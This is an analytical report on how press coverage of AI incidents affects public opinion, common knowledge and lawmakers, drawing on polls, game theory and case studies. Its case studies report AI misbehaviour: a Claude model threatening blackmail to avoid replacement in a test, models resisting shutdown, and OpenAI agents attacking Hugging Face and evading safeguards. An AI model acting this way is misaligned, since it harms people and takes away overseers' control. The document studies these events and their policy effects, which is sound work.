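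More people were also trying AI for themselves. Pew Research Center found that about half of American adults used chatbots in early 2026, up from a third in 2024. The effect of this on opinion is not obvious. In the YouGov poll, 62% of people who had seen others use AI but never used it themselves expected mostly or entirely negative effects, compared with 47% of all adults. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may avoid using it. If using AI does reassure people, growing use could hide some of the alarm that news stories cause.

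Statements by prominent people are the hardest influence to separate from the news, because the news reports them. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after only four months there, his warnings drew 142 million views on X, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. By the next afternoon, members of Congress from both parties were expressing alarm, and a senior Anthropic researcher had said he shared Coxon's fear. Someone who became worried that week may have seen Coxon's post, heard a senator or read a newspaper article about either. The influence could also have run the other way, if editors commissioned more stories because the subject was already popular online.

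Longer-term polling also counts against a simple link between coverage and concern. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes to AI improved for two years, then cooled in 2026. While attitudes were improving, recorded AI incidents were increasing, and so was the share of people who told Pew they had heard a lot about AI. Opinion can therefore improve as attention grows, perhaps because much of the coverage was favourable or because people found the products useful. The cooling was strongest among young adults, who also became more sceptical about AI's effect on jobs. Worries about work could explain this at least as well as stories about AI misbehaviour.

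Researchers could do better by asking the same questions shortly before and after a major story and recording where respondents heard about it. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) provides some of the data this would need. It asked 1,320 Americans in June and July 2026 how much they had heard about AI, repeated some questions from a survey in February and March, and separated heavy users of AI from light users and non-users. Another round after the summer could show whether concern rose even among people whose use of AI had not changed. Only an experiment like the one in 2017 could rule out most other explanations, and no one seems to have run one for AI news.

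### How long does attention last?

Attention to a single story usually fades within a week. King and colleagues report in their supplementary material that page views of the articles in the 2017 experiment fell by an average of 95.7% between the first day and the sixth. Discussion on Twitter faded over about the same period.

Nobody seems to have published comparable daily figures for readership or searches about an AI incident. Interest in the blackmail story probably did not rise and fall just once, because the larger study in June 2025, the viral clip in February 2026 and Anthropic's explanation in May 2026 each revived it. Each revival could reach people who had missed the earlier ones, so a story can stay in circulation for a year even if most readers lose interest within days each time.

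Other effects fade more slowly. The change in attitudes that Coppock and colleagues measured was still there after a month. General awareness of AI has lasted longer still. The share of Americans who told Pew Research Center they had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, and did not fall in any year between.

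## When does a technical result become common knowledge, and what do journalists add?

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. People's beliefs about what others know can determine whether they act. A senator who has read about the blackmail test may do nothing if she thinks none of her colleagues knows or cares about it. Pollsters ask people what they have heard about AI, but rarely what they think others have heard. News coverage can bring a published result closer to being common knowledge, and one experiment suggests that this shared awareness can matter more than the information itself.

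### Published, widely known and common

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose instructor will be late. Every student has heard this, which makes it mutual knowledge, but each may think she is the only one who has. Once a student says it aloud in front of the others, they all know that everyone knows.

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the term "common knowledge" in his 1969 book *Convention*, and in 1976 Robert Aumann gave the idea a mathematical form that economists took up. Let E(p) mean "everyone in the group knows p". Then E(E(p)) means that everyone knows that everyone knows p. The fact p is common knowledge if E(p), E(E(p)), E(E(E(p))) and so on are all true.

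Nobody can think through an endless series of facts about who knows what, so Lewis explained how one public event can make a proposition p common knowledge. Everyone must know that the event happened, anyone who knows this must also know that everyone else does, and anyone must be able to conclude p from it. Group members must also expect each other to reason alike. A document on a company's website usually fails the second condition, because a reader can't tell who else has opened it. A front-page story in a newspaper that the whole group reads comes much closer to meeting it.

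An announcement can change what people do even if they already know what it says. Suppose exactly two people at a barbecue have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not their own, so both know that someone is messy. The cook then says aloud that someone is messy and asks anyone who knows they are messy to wipe their face when he rings a bell. At the first ring, neither moves. Each now reasons that if their own face were clean, the other would have seen no messy face and wiped at once. At the second ring, both wipe their faces. Without the announcement, neither could have worked out that their own face was messy.

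Next Big Idea Club's *From Game Theory to Gossip* retells an old Soviet joke that illustrates the same idea. The KGB arrests a man for handing out leaflets, then finds that they are blank. He explains that he didn't need to write anything, because it was all so obvious. Passers-by learn nothing about the government from the leaflets, but they can see that other people are taking them too.

### Ten legislators and one finding

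Suppose ten legislators each read on their own that a commercial AI model made threats in a test, and all ten take the finding seriously. Each would sponsor a bill on safety testing, but only if sure that at least four others also take the finding seriously, because a bill with little support would waste time and invite ridicule.

Anna, one of the ten, knows her own view but doesn't know who else has read the finding. She can't be sure that four others would join her, so she waits. The other nine reason the same way, so nobody proposes the bill, even though it has twice as many potential sponsors as it needs.

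In this simple version, the legislators don't need full common knowledge. If a trusted adviser privately told each of them that the other nine were worried, each would be sure of at least four others, and all ten would sponsor the bill.

But legislators usually care more about what their colleagues will do than about what those colleagues think. Suppose each will sponsor the bill only if they are sure that at least four others will too. The adviser tells Anna that the other nine are worried. But as far as she knows, nobody has told Ben, who may think he is alone and do nothing. She has the same doubt about the other eight, so she waits.

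The adviser then tells Anna that Ben and the rest have received the same briefing. But Ben may not know that anyone else has been briefed, in which case he will expect the others to wait, and will wait himself. Anna can work this out, so she still doesn't act. Another private message would leave a similar doubt about what Ben thinks the others know.

A front-page story can remove the doubt in a morning if all ten read the paper and know that the others do. But the story may need to contain more than the finding. Anna knows that Ben could read that a model made threats and not care. A story that also quotes several of the ten as worried would give her better reason to count on them. Public promises work similarly. Chwe (2015) writes in *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge* that Chinese families gave up footbinding within a generation after reformers had them pledge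 publicly not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet.

Even then, the ten might do nothing. Michael Chwe, a political scientist, describes a march that millions of people would each join if a million others did. Everyone marching is a stable outcome, but so is everyone staying at home, because in both cases each person does what they expect the others to do. Common knowledge makes the bill possible, but someone still has to propose it.

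Legislators can also coordinate without a newspaper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Chwe's model of four people who will each join a revolt only if at least three take part. If each talks only to two neighbours in a ring, nobody joins, because each person knows of three willing people, counting themselves, but can't tell whether the neighbours know of three. If three of the four all talk to one another, those three revolt. In the same way, five of the ten legislators could settle the matter over lunch. The press matters more for people who seldom meet, such as members of rival parties.

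Perfect common knowledge may be out of reach, since no one can be certain that a colleague saw the front page. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed how much this could matter in theory. Two friends want to eat together wherever their favourite chef is working, but one of the chef's two restaurants is expensive to visit alone. When the chef is at that one, one friend emails the other, and their computers automatically confirm each message they receive, though any message may get lost. Rubinstein proved that perfectly rational friends would still choose the other restaurant after any finite number of confirmations. Most people would probably go to the expensive one after one or two. For real legislators, being fairly confident that their colleagues know is likely to be enough.

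### A soap opera in Oaxaca

People who learn something from the news normally also know that others have learned it, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Arias (2019), in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, separated them in San Bartolomé Quialana, a Mexican community of about 2,500 people. In 2013, working with UNESCO, he had residents hear a 57-minute audio soap opera that discouraged violence against women. It followed a local couple whose marriage turned violent.

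The community had a loudspeaker on the roof of its town hall, but steep slopes kept the sound from reaching some homes. Arias used this accident of geography, together with random invitations, to form four groups:

1. **Meeting.** Within the loudspeaker's reach, he invited randomly selected households to hear the programme together in a cafeteria.
2. **Loudspeaker only.** Other households in the same area could hear the broadcast but received no invitation.
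3. **Private CD.** Outside the loudspeaker's reach, randomly selected households received the programme on a CD. The staff who delivered it hinted that the household might be the only one.
4. **Comparison.** The remaining households outside the loudspeaker's reach received nothing.

Over the following days, interviewers surveyed 340 people in 200 households. The table compares each of the first three groups with the fourth, after adjusting for age, sex, education and distance from the town hall. The first two columns of results are in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers vary.

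| Group | People surveyed | Belief that the community sees the violence as a serious problem | Overall index of attitudes | Signed a petition for a women's support group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 96 | +0.63 | +0.35 | +16 points |
| Loudspeaker only | 82 | +0.43 | +0.19 (unclear) | +1 point (unclear) |
| Private CD | 59 | −0.14 (unclear) | −0.12 (unclear) | −3 points (unclear) |

"Unclear" means that chance could easily explain the difference. The private CD had no detectable effect on any outcome, although every household that received it seems to have played it. The script told listeners that the people of Quialana believed beating women was wrong, but hearing this in private did not seem to persuade them, perhaps because they had no sign that their neighbours had heard it too.

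The public broadcast changed what people thought their neighbours believed, even when they weren't invited to the meeting. The invitation seems to have mattered more for whether people signed the petition. Only about a quarter of the invited households came to the cafeteria, but people learned from the invitation that others would be listening.

Inviting people to the meeting also made them more pessimistic about whether the violence would decline than giving them a CD did. Arias suggests that they may have realised how common it was, or expected some men to react badly to women speaking out. Widespread coverage of AI misbehaviour could discourage people in a similar way, if they learn that everyone knows about a problem and no one has fixed it.

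The study has important limits. It took place in one small community, and Arias did not choose at random who lived within reach of the loudspeaker. The two areas looked alike on the characteristics he could check, but they may have differed in other ways. The CD group was so small that the study could have missed a modest effect. Public listeners may also have learned what answers sounded acceptable without changing how they behaved at home. Fear of the neighbours' disapproval probably affects attitudes to domestic violence much more than it affects belief in a laboratory result.

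Still, the study is a reason to be cautious about the German experiment in which readers learned facts from a news site but did not change their attitudes. Each reader read the altered story alone, so the experiment would have missed most of any effect that comes from discussing the news or seeing others react to it.

### Why advertisers pay for a shared audience

People who buy a fashionable shoe also want to know that others have heard of it. *Culture, Circles, and Commercials* (Chwe, 1998) argues that this is why sellers of such "social" goods tend to advertise on popular and expensive television shows, where each viewer knows that a great many others are watching the same advertisement. If advertisers wanted only to inform individuals, ten programmes with a million viewers each would be worth about as much to them as one programme with ten million.

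Nyhan (2005) lists cars, trainers and beer among these goods and explains that their makers pay extra for this audience. The extreme case is the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season. Apple used it to introduce the Macintosh, which was a social good in this sense because buyers would want a computer that other people also used.

This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because popular shows may attract more attentive viewers, or people who watch little else, and advertisers might pay more for either. But the pattern fits Arias's result. It also suggests that one prominent story may do more to make an AI finding common knowledge than mentions in ten specialist newsletters with the same total readership.

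### What reporters do with a system card

Even if every AI adviser in Washington had read all 120 pages of Anthropic's May 2025 system card, each would still have had to guess which of its many findings the others had noticed. The economist Thomas Schelling described a similar problem, in which a couple who lose each other in a department store can still meet if each goes to the place that both will think of as the obvious one. Reporters selected the same half-page from the card, which made the blackmail test the obvious finding to talk about.

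Journalists also put the result in plain language. Instead of "rollouts" and "system prompts", they described a threat to expose an affair, which a legislator could repeat without an engineer's help. They then named it "the blackmail test", so people could refer to it without describing the emails, the fictional company or the replacement model. Finally, they mentioned the result often enough to keep the name familiar.

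A fact is common knowledge in a group when speakers can take it for granted. If a senator asks why anyone should trust a company "after the blackmail test", she assumes her audience knows about the test. If nobody asks what she means, she was probably right. By 2026, guests on a Fox Business programme could argue about how researchers had designed the blackmail study, and they evidently expected viewers to follow.

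The story may be common knowledge among people who work on AI policy but little more than a vague memory among the wider public. Only about half of American adults had heard of Claude by June 2026. Pollsters could check by asking people how many of their colleagues or friends they think have heard of the test.

Journalists can also get a company to acknowledge a result in public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a waiter who spills gravy on a guest's dress and says it was his fault. The guest already knew this, but now she also knows that he knows. A company that reports a finding in a system card has admitted it to anyone who reads the card. When its executives answer a reporter's questions about the finding, far more people learn that the company knows, which makes it harder for the company to claim later that the problem surprised it.

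### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Unlike the blackmail test, which reporters had to find, Jacob Coxon's warning was already spreading on social media when they began to write about it. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a language model acquires its basic abilities, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On the evening of 8 September 2026, he resigned in seven posts on X. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* quotes the first, which accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He added that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

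Others had said much the same. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and the more than 1,100 employees of AI companies who signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Lichtenberg also compares the audiences of earlier resignation posts. The table's figure for Coxon comes from *I Agree With Jacob*, by the technology blogger paddo (2026).

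| Person | Resigned from | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | OpenAI | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Anthropic | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Anthropic | 169 million by 13 September |

Coxon's view count was about 28 times Leike's, although the counts cover different periods and one person can account for several views. Seniority can't explain the difference, because Leike had helped lead OpenAI's safety research, while Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and was almost unknown.

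Lichtenberg and others mostly explain the difference by timing. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) argues that earlier warnings had little effect, but that by September the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and a series of AI breakthroughs had made people more receptive. Lichtenberg points to growing opposition to data centres, which had given many people a reason to distrust AI companies. In the same week, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which its models had broken into real systems during testing.

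Timing can't be the whole explanation. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, had publicly asked whether things were moving too fast just hours before Coxon's post. Clark was more senior, yet the coverage centred on Coxon. Clark said he was unsure, whereas Coxon wrote about everyone dying within a few years, which is far easier to remember and repeat.

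Luck may also have helped Coxon's warning spread. Lichtenberg describes information cascades, in which people copy the visible choices of others rather than judge for themselves. A few early shares by prominent accounts can determine which of two similar posts spreads. If that happened here, the size of Coxon's audience is poor evidence that his warning was better founded than Sharma's.

### What did X do, and what did the press do?

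The posts spread quickly on X. Anyone who opened the first one could see a view count in the millions, and so knew that a huge number of other people had seen it too. According to TRT Haber's Turkish report *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı*, the investor Bill Ackman and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang were among those who responded.

X also let Coxon's colleagues reply to the same audience. He had claimed that senior people in the industry spoke carefully to the press but voiced their fears in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Each reply may have made the next one less risky. But the July letter had already made many insiders'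 worries public.

A senator can learn from a colleague's published comments whether that colleague has seen the post or takes it seriously, which a view count doesn't show. Reports soon included comments from politicians in both parties.

Journalists also brought separate statements together. Within hours, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Coxon's resignation alongside Hubinger's agreement and his admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligent systems. Readers who saw only Coxon's first post could have dismissed him as one unhappy employee, but that was harder once they read that a senior colleague still at the company agreed.

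The press also carried the warning to people who don't use X or read English. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed the posts in Turkish, and Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* printed most of them in Croatian. Both articles kept Coxon's statement that this was not a marketing stunt.

Interviews added facts that help readers judge Coxon. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he told Axios he had left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, though he still owned some in OpenAI. He also said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but was worried about where competition was leading the industry. "Whistleblower" is therefore a poor description, since most readers would expect a whistleblower to reveal wrongdoing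 from the inside.

Reporters therefore did little to attract the initial audience, but they did a good deal to establish what that audience could reasonably conclude. However, many people who saw the first post probably never read the interview.

### When the shared version is wrong

Lewis later regretted the term "common knowledge", because nothing in his account guarantees that what people share is knowledge, or even true. A distorted version of a result can therefore meet his conditions. If a group of legislators all believe a false headline, and all expect the others to believe it, they can act on it together just as well as they could on a true one.

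Coxon's warning changed quickly in the retelling. Italiano (2026), in *Top Anthropic Researcher Quits Over AI Safety Fears*, overstated his seniority in the headline and said the "labs" believed AI could kill everyone by 2030. Coxon had written about the beliefs of people who build AI, who may disagree with their employers. Accounts of Hubinger's estimate also differ. Lichtenberg gives it without conditions, while The Free Press Journal says it applies if there is no stronger regulation or coordinated slowdown. paddo shortens the period from the next ten years to "this decade", which had only about four years left.

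A shared error is harder to correct than a private one. Someone who reads a correction learns the truth, but may still expect everyone else to believe the original story, and so keep acting as if it were true. A correction would need roughly as much publicity as the error to change what people think others believe, and few corrections get that much.

People can also agree on a fact and disagree about what it means. Newsit's *Τζέικομπ Κόξον*, a Greek profile, reports that supporters of rapid AI development saw Coxon's resignation as part of an organised plan to bring in stricter rules. Coxon said he had made the decision alone and only then asked friends and people in the AI safety community for advice. They hurried to share his posts. Readers will see this as friends helping to spread a sincere warning or as a campaign, depending on whether they trust him.

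Aumann proved that if two perfectly rational people start from the same beliefs, and their estimates of how likely something is are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal. When two camps know each other's views about Coxon and still disagree, they must have started from different assumptions or fallen short of perfect rationality. One camp may have assumed from the start that AI companies exaggerate danger for profit, and the other that insiders usually play it down. More coverage of the same posts won't settle their disagreement.

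New facts might help, but only if they bear on the right question. Coxon gave up shares, which is evidence that he meant what he said, but not that his former colleagues are as frightened as he claimed or that their fears are justified.

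## Do legislators and regulators act on what the press reports?

Within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation, members of Congress from both parties called for new AI rules. Stories about AI misbehaviour have often led politicians to comment or to demand documents from a company, but they have rarely led to a law or a penalty.

It helps to separate four levels of response:

1. **Mention.** A legislator or official refers to the story in a speech, a debate or a post.
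2. **Inquiry.** Someone with official authority demands an explanation, for example by letter, at a hearing or through a formal investigation.
3. **Rule.** A legislature or regulator adopts a binding requirement. A bill that has not passed is only a proposed rule.
4. **Enforcement.** An authority acts against a particular company, by fining it, ordering it to change or blocking its product.

A mention by officials does little more than embarrass a company, while an inquiry occupies its lawyers and may uncover documents. Only rules and enforcement can force a company to change. Officials sometimes go straight to enforcement, as Malaysia and Indonesia did when they blocked Grok over its sexualised images.

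Even enforcement may achieve little if the penalty is small. The prize-winning articles in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* describe an internal document in which Meta anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion over scam advertising. According to another document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam advertisements that carried a higher legal risk. The largest penalty it expected was worth less than eight weeks of that income. According to the same document, Meta's leadership had decided to act only when regulators were about to. A Meta spokesman denied that this was company policy.

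### Does Congress follow the news about AI?

It is hard to show that news leads politicians even to mention AI, because an important event can prompt both articles and political comment. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for patterns in three collections of American texts from January 2017 to December 2019: about 4.9 million Twitter posts by the public with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. He used keywords to identify three frames: innovation, ethics, and competition with other countries, mainly China.

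Schiff counted the texts week by week and compared two groups at a time. For the newspaper and Congress, his model had this form:

C = a + bN + e

Here C is the number of posts by Congress in a given week and N is the number of Times articles that week. b shows how closely C follows N, a is a constant, and e covers everything else. An ordinary regression assumes that e in one week is unrelated to e in the next, but interest in AI was growing and one busy week often followed another. Two series that both rise for three years can look connected when they are not. Schiff therefore used ARIMA, a method that allows for trends and for carry-over between weeks.

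The table shows how much more Congress posted in weeks when the public or the newspaper was one standard deviation more active than usual. "Unclear" means the result was not statistically significant.

| Subject | When the public posted more | When The New York Times published more |
|---|---|---|
| All AI | +22.4% | +13.1% |
| Innovation | +20.2% | +18.0% |
| Ethics | +13.1% (unclear) | +13.6% (unclear) |
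| Competition | +3.7% (unclear) | +3.7% (unclear) |

The average in Schiff's model was 6.66 posts a week for the whole of Congress, so an increase of 13.1% is less than one extra post a week. The Times also published 8.5% more articles about AI in weeks when Congress posted more, so politicians may have been prompting coverage as well as responding to it.

To come closer to measuring cause and effect, Schiff also used a model called vector autoregression, which predicts each group's activity from what all three groups did in the previous two weeks. The public's posts still predicted Congress's posts and explained about 9–10% of the variation in them. The newspaper's effect was weaker, and its margin of error included zero.

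AI misbehaviour fits best under ethics, where Schiff found no clear influence from either the public or the press, though this does not rule it out. The estimated influence of ethics articles is about as large as that of all articles, but it is less certain, partly because Congress posted about ethics only 413 times in three years. The keywords also separated the newspaper's articles poorly, since 90% counted as innovation and 68% as ethics, so more than half counted as both.

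The share of Congress's AI posts that dealt with ethics rose from almost zero to about half over the period, while the public's interest in ethics rose only slightly. Experts or campaigners may have influenced this shift more than the public did, but the study did not measure their influence. Schiff also warns that his models leave out events that could have prompted both articles and posts. The data measure only mentions and end three years before ChatGPT.

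### When the press covers the legislators

There is better evidence that coverage of politicians themselves changes what they do. In *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (2010), the economists James Snyder and David Strömberg used the fact that newspaper markets and congressional districts often don't match. A newspaper whose readers nearly all live in one district has good reason to write about that district's representative. If its readers live in five districts, it gives each representative less attention, however hard that representative works.

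Snyder and Strömberg found that voters in poorly covered districts were less likely to know who represented them. Their representatives testified less often at congressional hearings and voted with their party more often, and the districts received less federal money. How well a newspaper's market fits a district has little to do with how diligent its representative is, so the coverage probably caused at least part of these differences.

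The study suggests that representatives work harder when their voters can find out what they do. A short article in a local newspaper about how the local representative voted on AI might therefore have more effect than a national story about a blackmailing chatbot, which doesn't give readers that information. But many local newspapers have closed or shrunk since the period the study covers.

### The blackmail test in Congress and the House of Lords

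Anthropic itself brought the blackmail test to legislators' attention. On 5 June 2025, two weeks after the system card appeared, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the test in a guest essay for The New York Times. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he argued against a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws and wanted Congress to require transparency from AI companies instead. Congress soon dropped the freeze, but the essay's influence is hard to judge because state officials from both parties had also opposed the freeze.

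On 25 June, Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, testified to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. According to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked him about the test, which Dunn had read about in Clark's own newsletter. Dunn said that Claude had tried to blackmail the "chief engineer" with damaging information that it had made no apparent effort to verify, and asked whether he should worry about what his own computer might do with his banking data.

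Dunn kept the most important caveat and repeated it: "in this experiment, and I emphasized it was an experiment". But he did not mention that the company was fictional or that the researchers had left Claude only two options. He was unsure whether the model was ChatGPT or Claude. He also said it had resisted being turned off "despite clear instructions to the contrary". Anthropic's description of the May test includes no such instruction, so he may have combined two experiments.

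Clark told Dunn not to worry, because AI companies publish this kind of research and increasingly do it with the government. He added that Americans would not hear about the same behaviour in Chinese models. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Zvi's commentary on the hearing, notes that Clark had already raised the blackmail findings in his opening statement. Zvi objects that publishing the research doesn't explain why nobody should worry. That seems right, since publication makes Dunn more likely to hear about a danger but doesn't by itself reduce it.

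Lord Goldsmith gave the House of Lords a shorter version on 8 January 2026, in a debate about keeping advanced AI under control. He described an experiment in which an Anthropic system "attempted to blackmail its managing engineer" after learning that it would be shut down (Hansard, 2026). He called it an experiment but didn't mention that the company was fictional or that the system's choices were restricted. He presented the test as a glimpse of losing control of AI, which is a stronger claim than the test supports, because the researchers had built the scenario to bring out this behaviour.

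In the same debate, Lord Clement-Jones made a more general claim, citing the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to Hansard, he said that "AI systems and experiments" had put their own preservation above human safety. He probably said or meant "AI systems in experiments", in which case the one-word error removed his only caveat, that the behaviour occurred in experiments.

The minister, Lord Leong, did not discuss the blackmail test in his reply. He said that the government's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, and that a research project on keeping AI controllable would distribute up to £15 million. He did not promise a bill, and personally thought it would be very difficult to cover all of AI in one.

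Neither case went much beyond a mention. Dunn got a public explanation from the company, but only in a single exchange at a hearing about China. The press may not have been essential to either speech. Dunn cited the newsletter, and two other speakers in the Lords thanked ControlAI, a campaign group, for helping them prepare.

No bill in Congress seems to cite the blackmail test. The closest wording is in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed in September 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the act's list of risks includes "scheming behavior". The senators could have taken that phrase from other research, such as Apollo's, as easily as from reports about blackmail.

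The bill would make the Department of Energy test any model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and would fine companies at least $1 million a day for not complying. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a page that tracks the bill, shows no action since the Senate referred it to a committee on 29 September 2025.

At the hearing where Dunn spoke, another press story had a clearer link to a proposed law. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, cited a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AI that matched human abilities. He said that companies should build safer AI instead of bunkers, and that this was why he was working on an "AGI Safety Act". The press was not his only source of vivid examples, as he had just shown the committee a film clip of a robot army.

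### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

Jeff Horwitz's Reuters report on Meta's chatbot rules appeared on 14 August 2025. The rules allowed the chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, give false medical information and help users argue that black people are less intelligent than white people. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots (Reuters, quoted in Willison 2025).

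Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. The reporting therefore had its first effect before publication. According to 2LT's *U.S. senator opens investigation into Meta over AI protections* (2025), the company called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent". In ARY News' *Meta probed over AI chatbot talk with children*, a spokesperson said that Meta's policies prohibit content that sexualises children. That was accurate once Meta had removed the passages, but the company did not explain how they had got into the document.

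Officials responded quickly:

| Date in 2025 | Response | Level | Reason or link to the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Two Republican senators call for an investigation | Mention | The document that Reuters had revealed |
| 15 August | Hawley opens a Senate inquiry | Inquiry | "New disturbing reporting" |
| 19 August | Senators from both parties write to Meta | Inquiry | A footnote to another Reuters story about a Meta chatbot |
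| August | 44 attorneys general write to AI companies | Mention | A whistleblower group calls it a result |
| September | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders companies to supply information | Inquiry | The same group calls it a result |
| 18 September | Hawley writes to Meta again | Inquiry | "Recent testimony" |

The link to the press is clearest in the first few days. *U.S. Senators Call for Meta Probe after Reuters Report* (LeadingAge Ohio, 2025), which reprints a Reuters article, quotes Senator Josh Hawley's complaint that Meta changed the document "only after Meta got CAUGHT". The press release announcing his inquiry, *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), cites the new reporting as the reason for demanding Meta's records. The Sun's *US senator probes Meta over AI chatbot interactions with children* reports that he gave the company until 19 September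 to hand them over. He wanted to know who had approved the rules and how long they had applied.

The letter of 19 August had a broader purpose. Chalfant (2025), in *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots*, writes that it followed Reuters stories about the chatbot rules and about Mark Zuckerberg's impatience with the slow pace of Meta's work on AI. In the copy published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2025), the senators cite another Reuters story, about a retired man who never came home after a Meta chatbot invited him to meet. They also cite academic research and ask what Meta does when a child seems to be at risk of self-harm.

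The claim that the Reuters story led to the later steps depends mainly on AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a list of leaks compiled by a group that supports whistleblowers in AI. It includes the letter from the attorneys general and the FTC inquiry among the story's results. The FTC, which protects American consumers, sent its orders to seven companies that offer chatbots, including OpenAI and Google's parent company. Such orders let it collect information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. An inquiry that broad probably had causes besides one report about Meta.

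AIWI is quick to credit the press in other cases too. It lists a French police raid on xAI's offices as a consequence of a Washington Post story published a few days earlier. But police usually need more than a few days to prepare a raid, and AIWI itself writes that criminal investigations "expanded" afterwards, so some must already have been under way.

The case has produced little law so far. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed the GUARD Act to protect children from chatbots, but Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026) reported that Congress "keeps dithering" over AI. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, but its sponsor had introduced the bill that January, seven months before the Reuters report. By early October 2026, no regulator seems to have fined Meta over the chatbot rules. The Reuters report quickly led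 to inquiries, but Hawley's question about who approved the rules still doesn't seem to have an official public answer.

### New bills after the 2026 intrusions

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Two days later, Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) covered the AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, and would require companies to report incidents. FindLaw lists some of the conditions for an order: the model hides its abilities, evades a shutdown, or causes at least ten deaths or more than $100 million in damage.

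Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) also links the bill to the attack. Two days is very little time to write a bill, so Lieu and Moran may have had much of the text ready. They also used the press, since Politico saw the text before any other outlet.

The FRONTIER Act, which other House members introduced in the same week, had a longer history. CFO Dive reports that it would let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Two of its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, had already drafted a section on governing the most advanced AI in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) by 2 June, seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. After Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models on 30 July, Trahan called for hearings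 and said, "We can't run AI safety on the honor system."

Coxon's warning in September drew a broader reaction from politicians than earlier warnings from AI company staff, according to *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Those who responded included lawmakers who seldom speak forcefully about AI. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of the House. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wrote that Washington needed to wake up. Senator Ted Cruz, whose committee oversees the department that employs the government's AI safety researchers, discussed legislation on daytime television.

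Nearly all of this consisted of mentions. Hawley and Blumenthal did each send OpenAI a letter demanding answers, but Hawley's was about the Hugging Face attack and Blumenthal's was about reports that OpenAI's agents had tried more widely to evade safeguards. Coxon's accusation that companies were racing ahead irresponsibly gave the senators little to investigate, while the attack had a date, a victim and a company that had admitted what happened.

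On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, California's governor signed the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. Coxon can't have caused it to pass, because the legislature had already approved it. In the US Senate, Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were still writing an AI bill. Thune had told Reuters in July that it would cover "catastrophic risks". By early October, Congress had not passed any of these federal bills.

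### Was it the coverage or something else?

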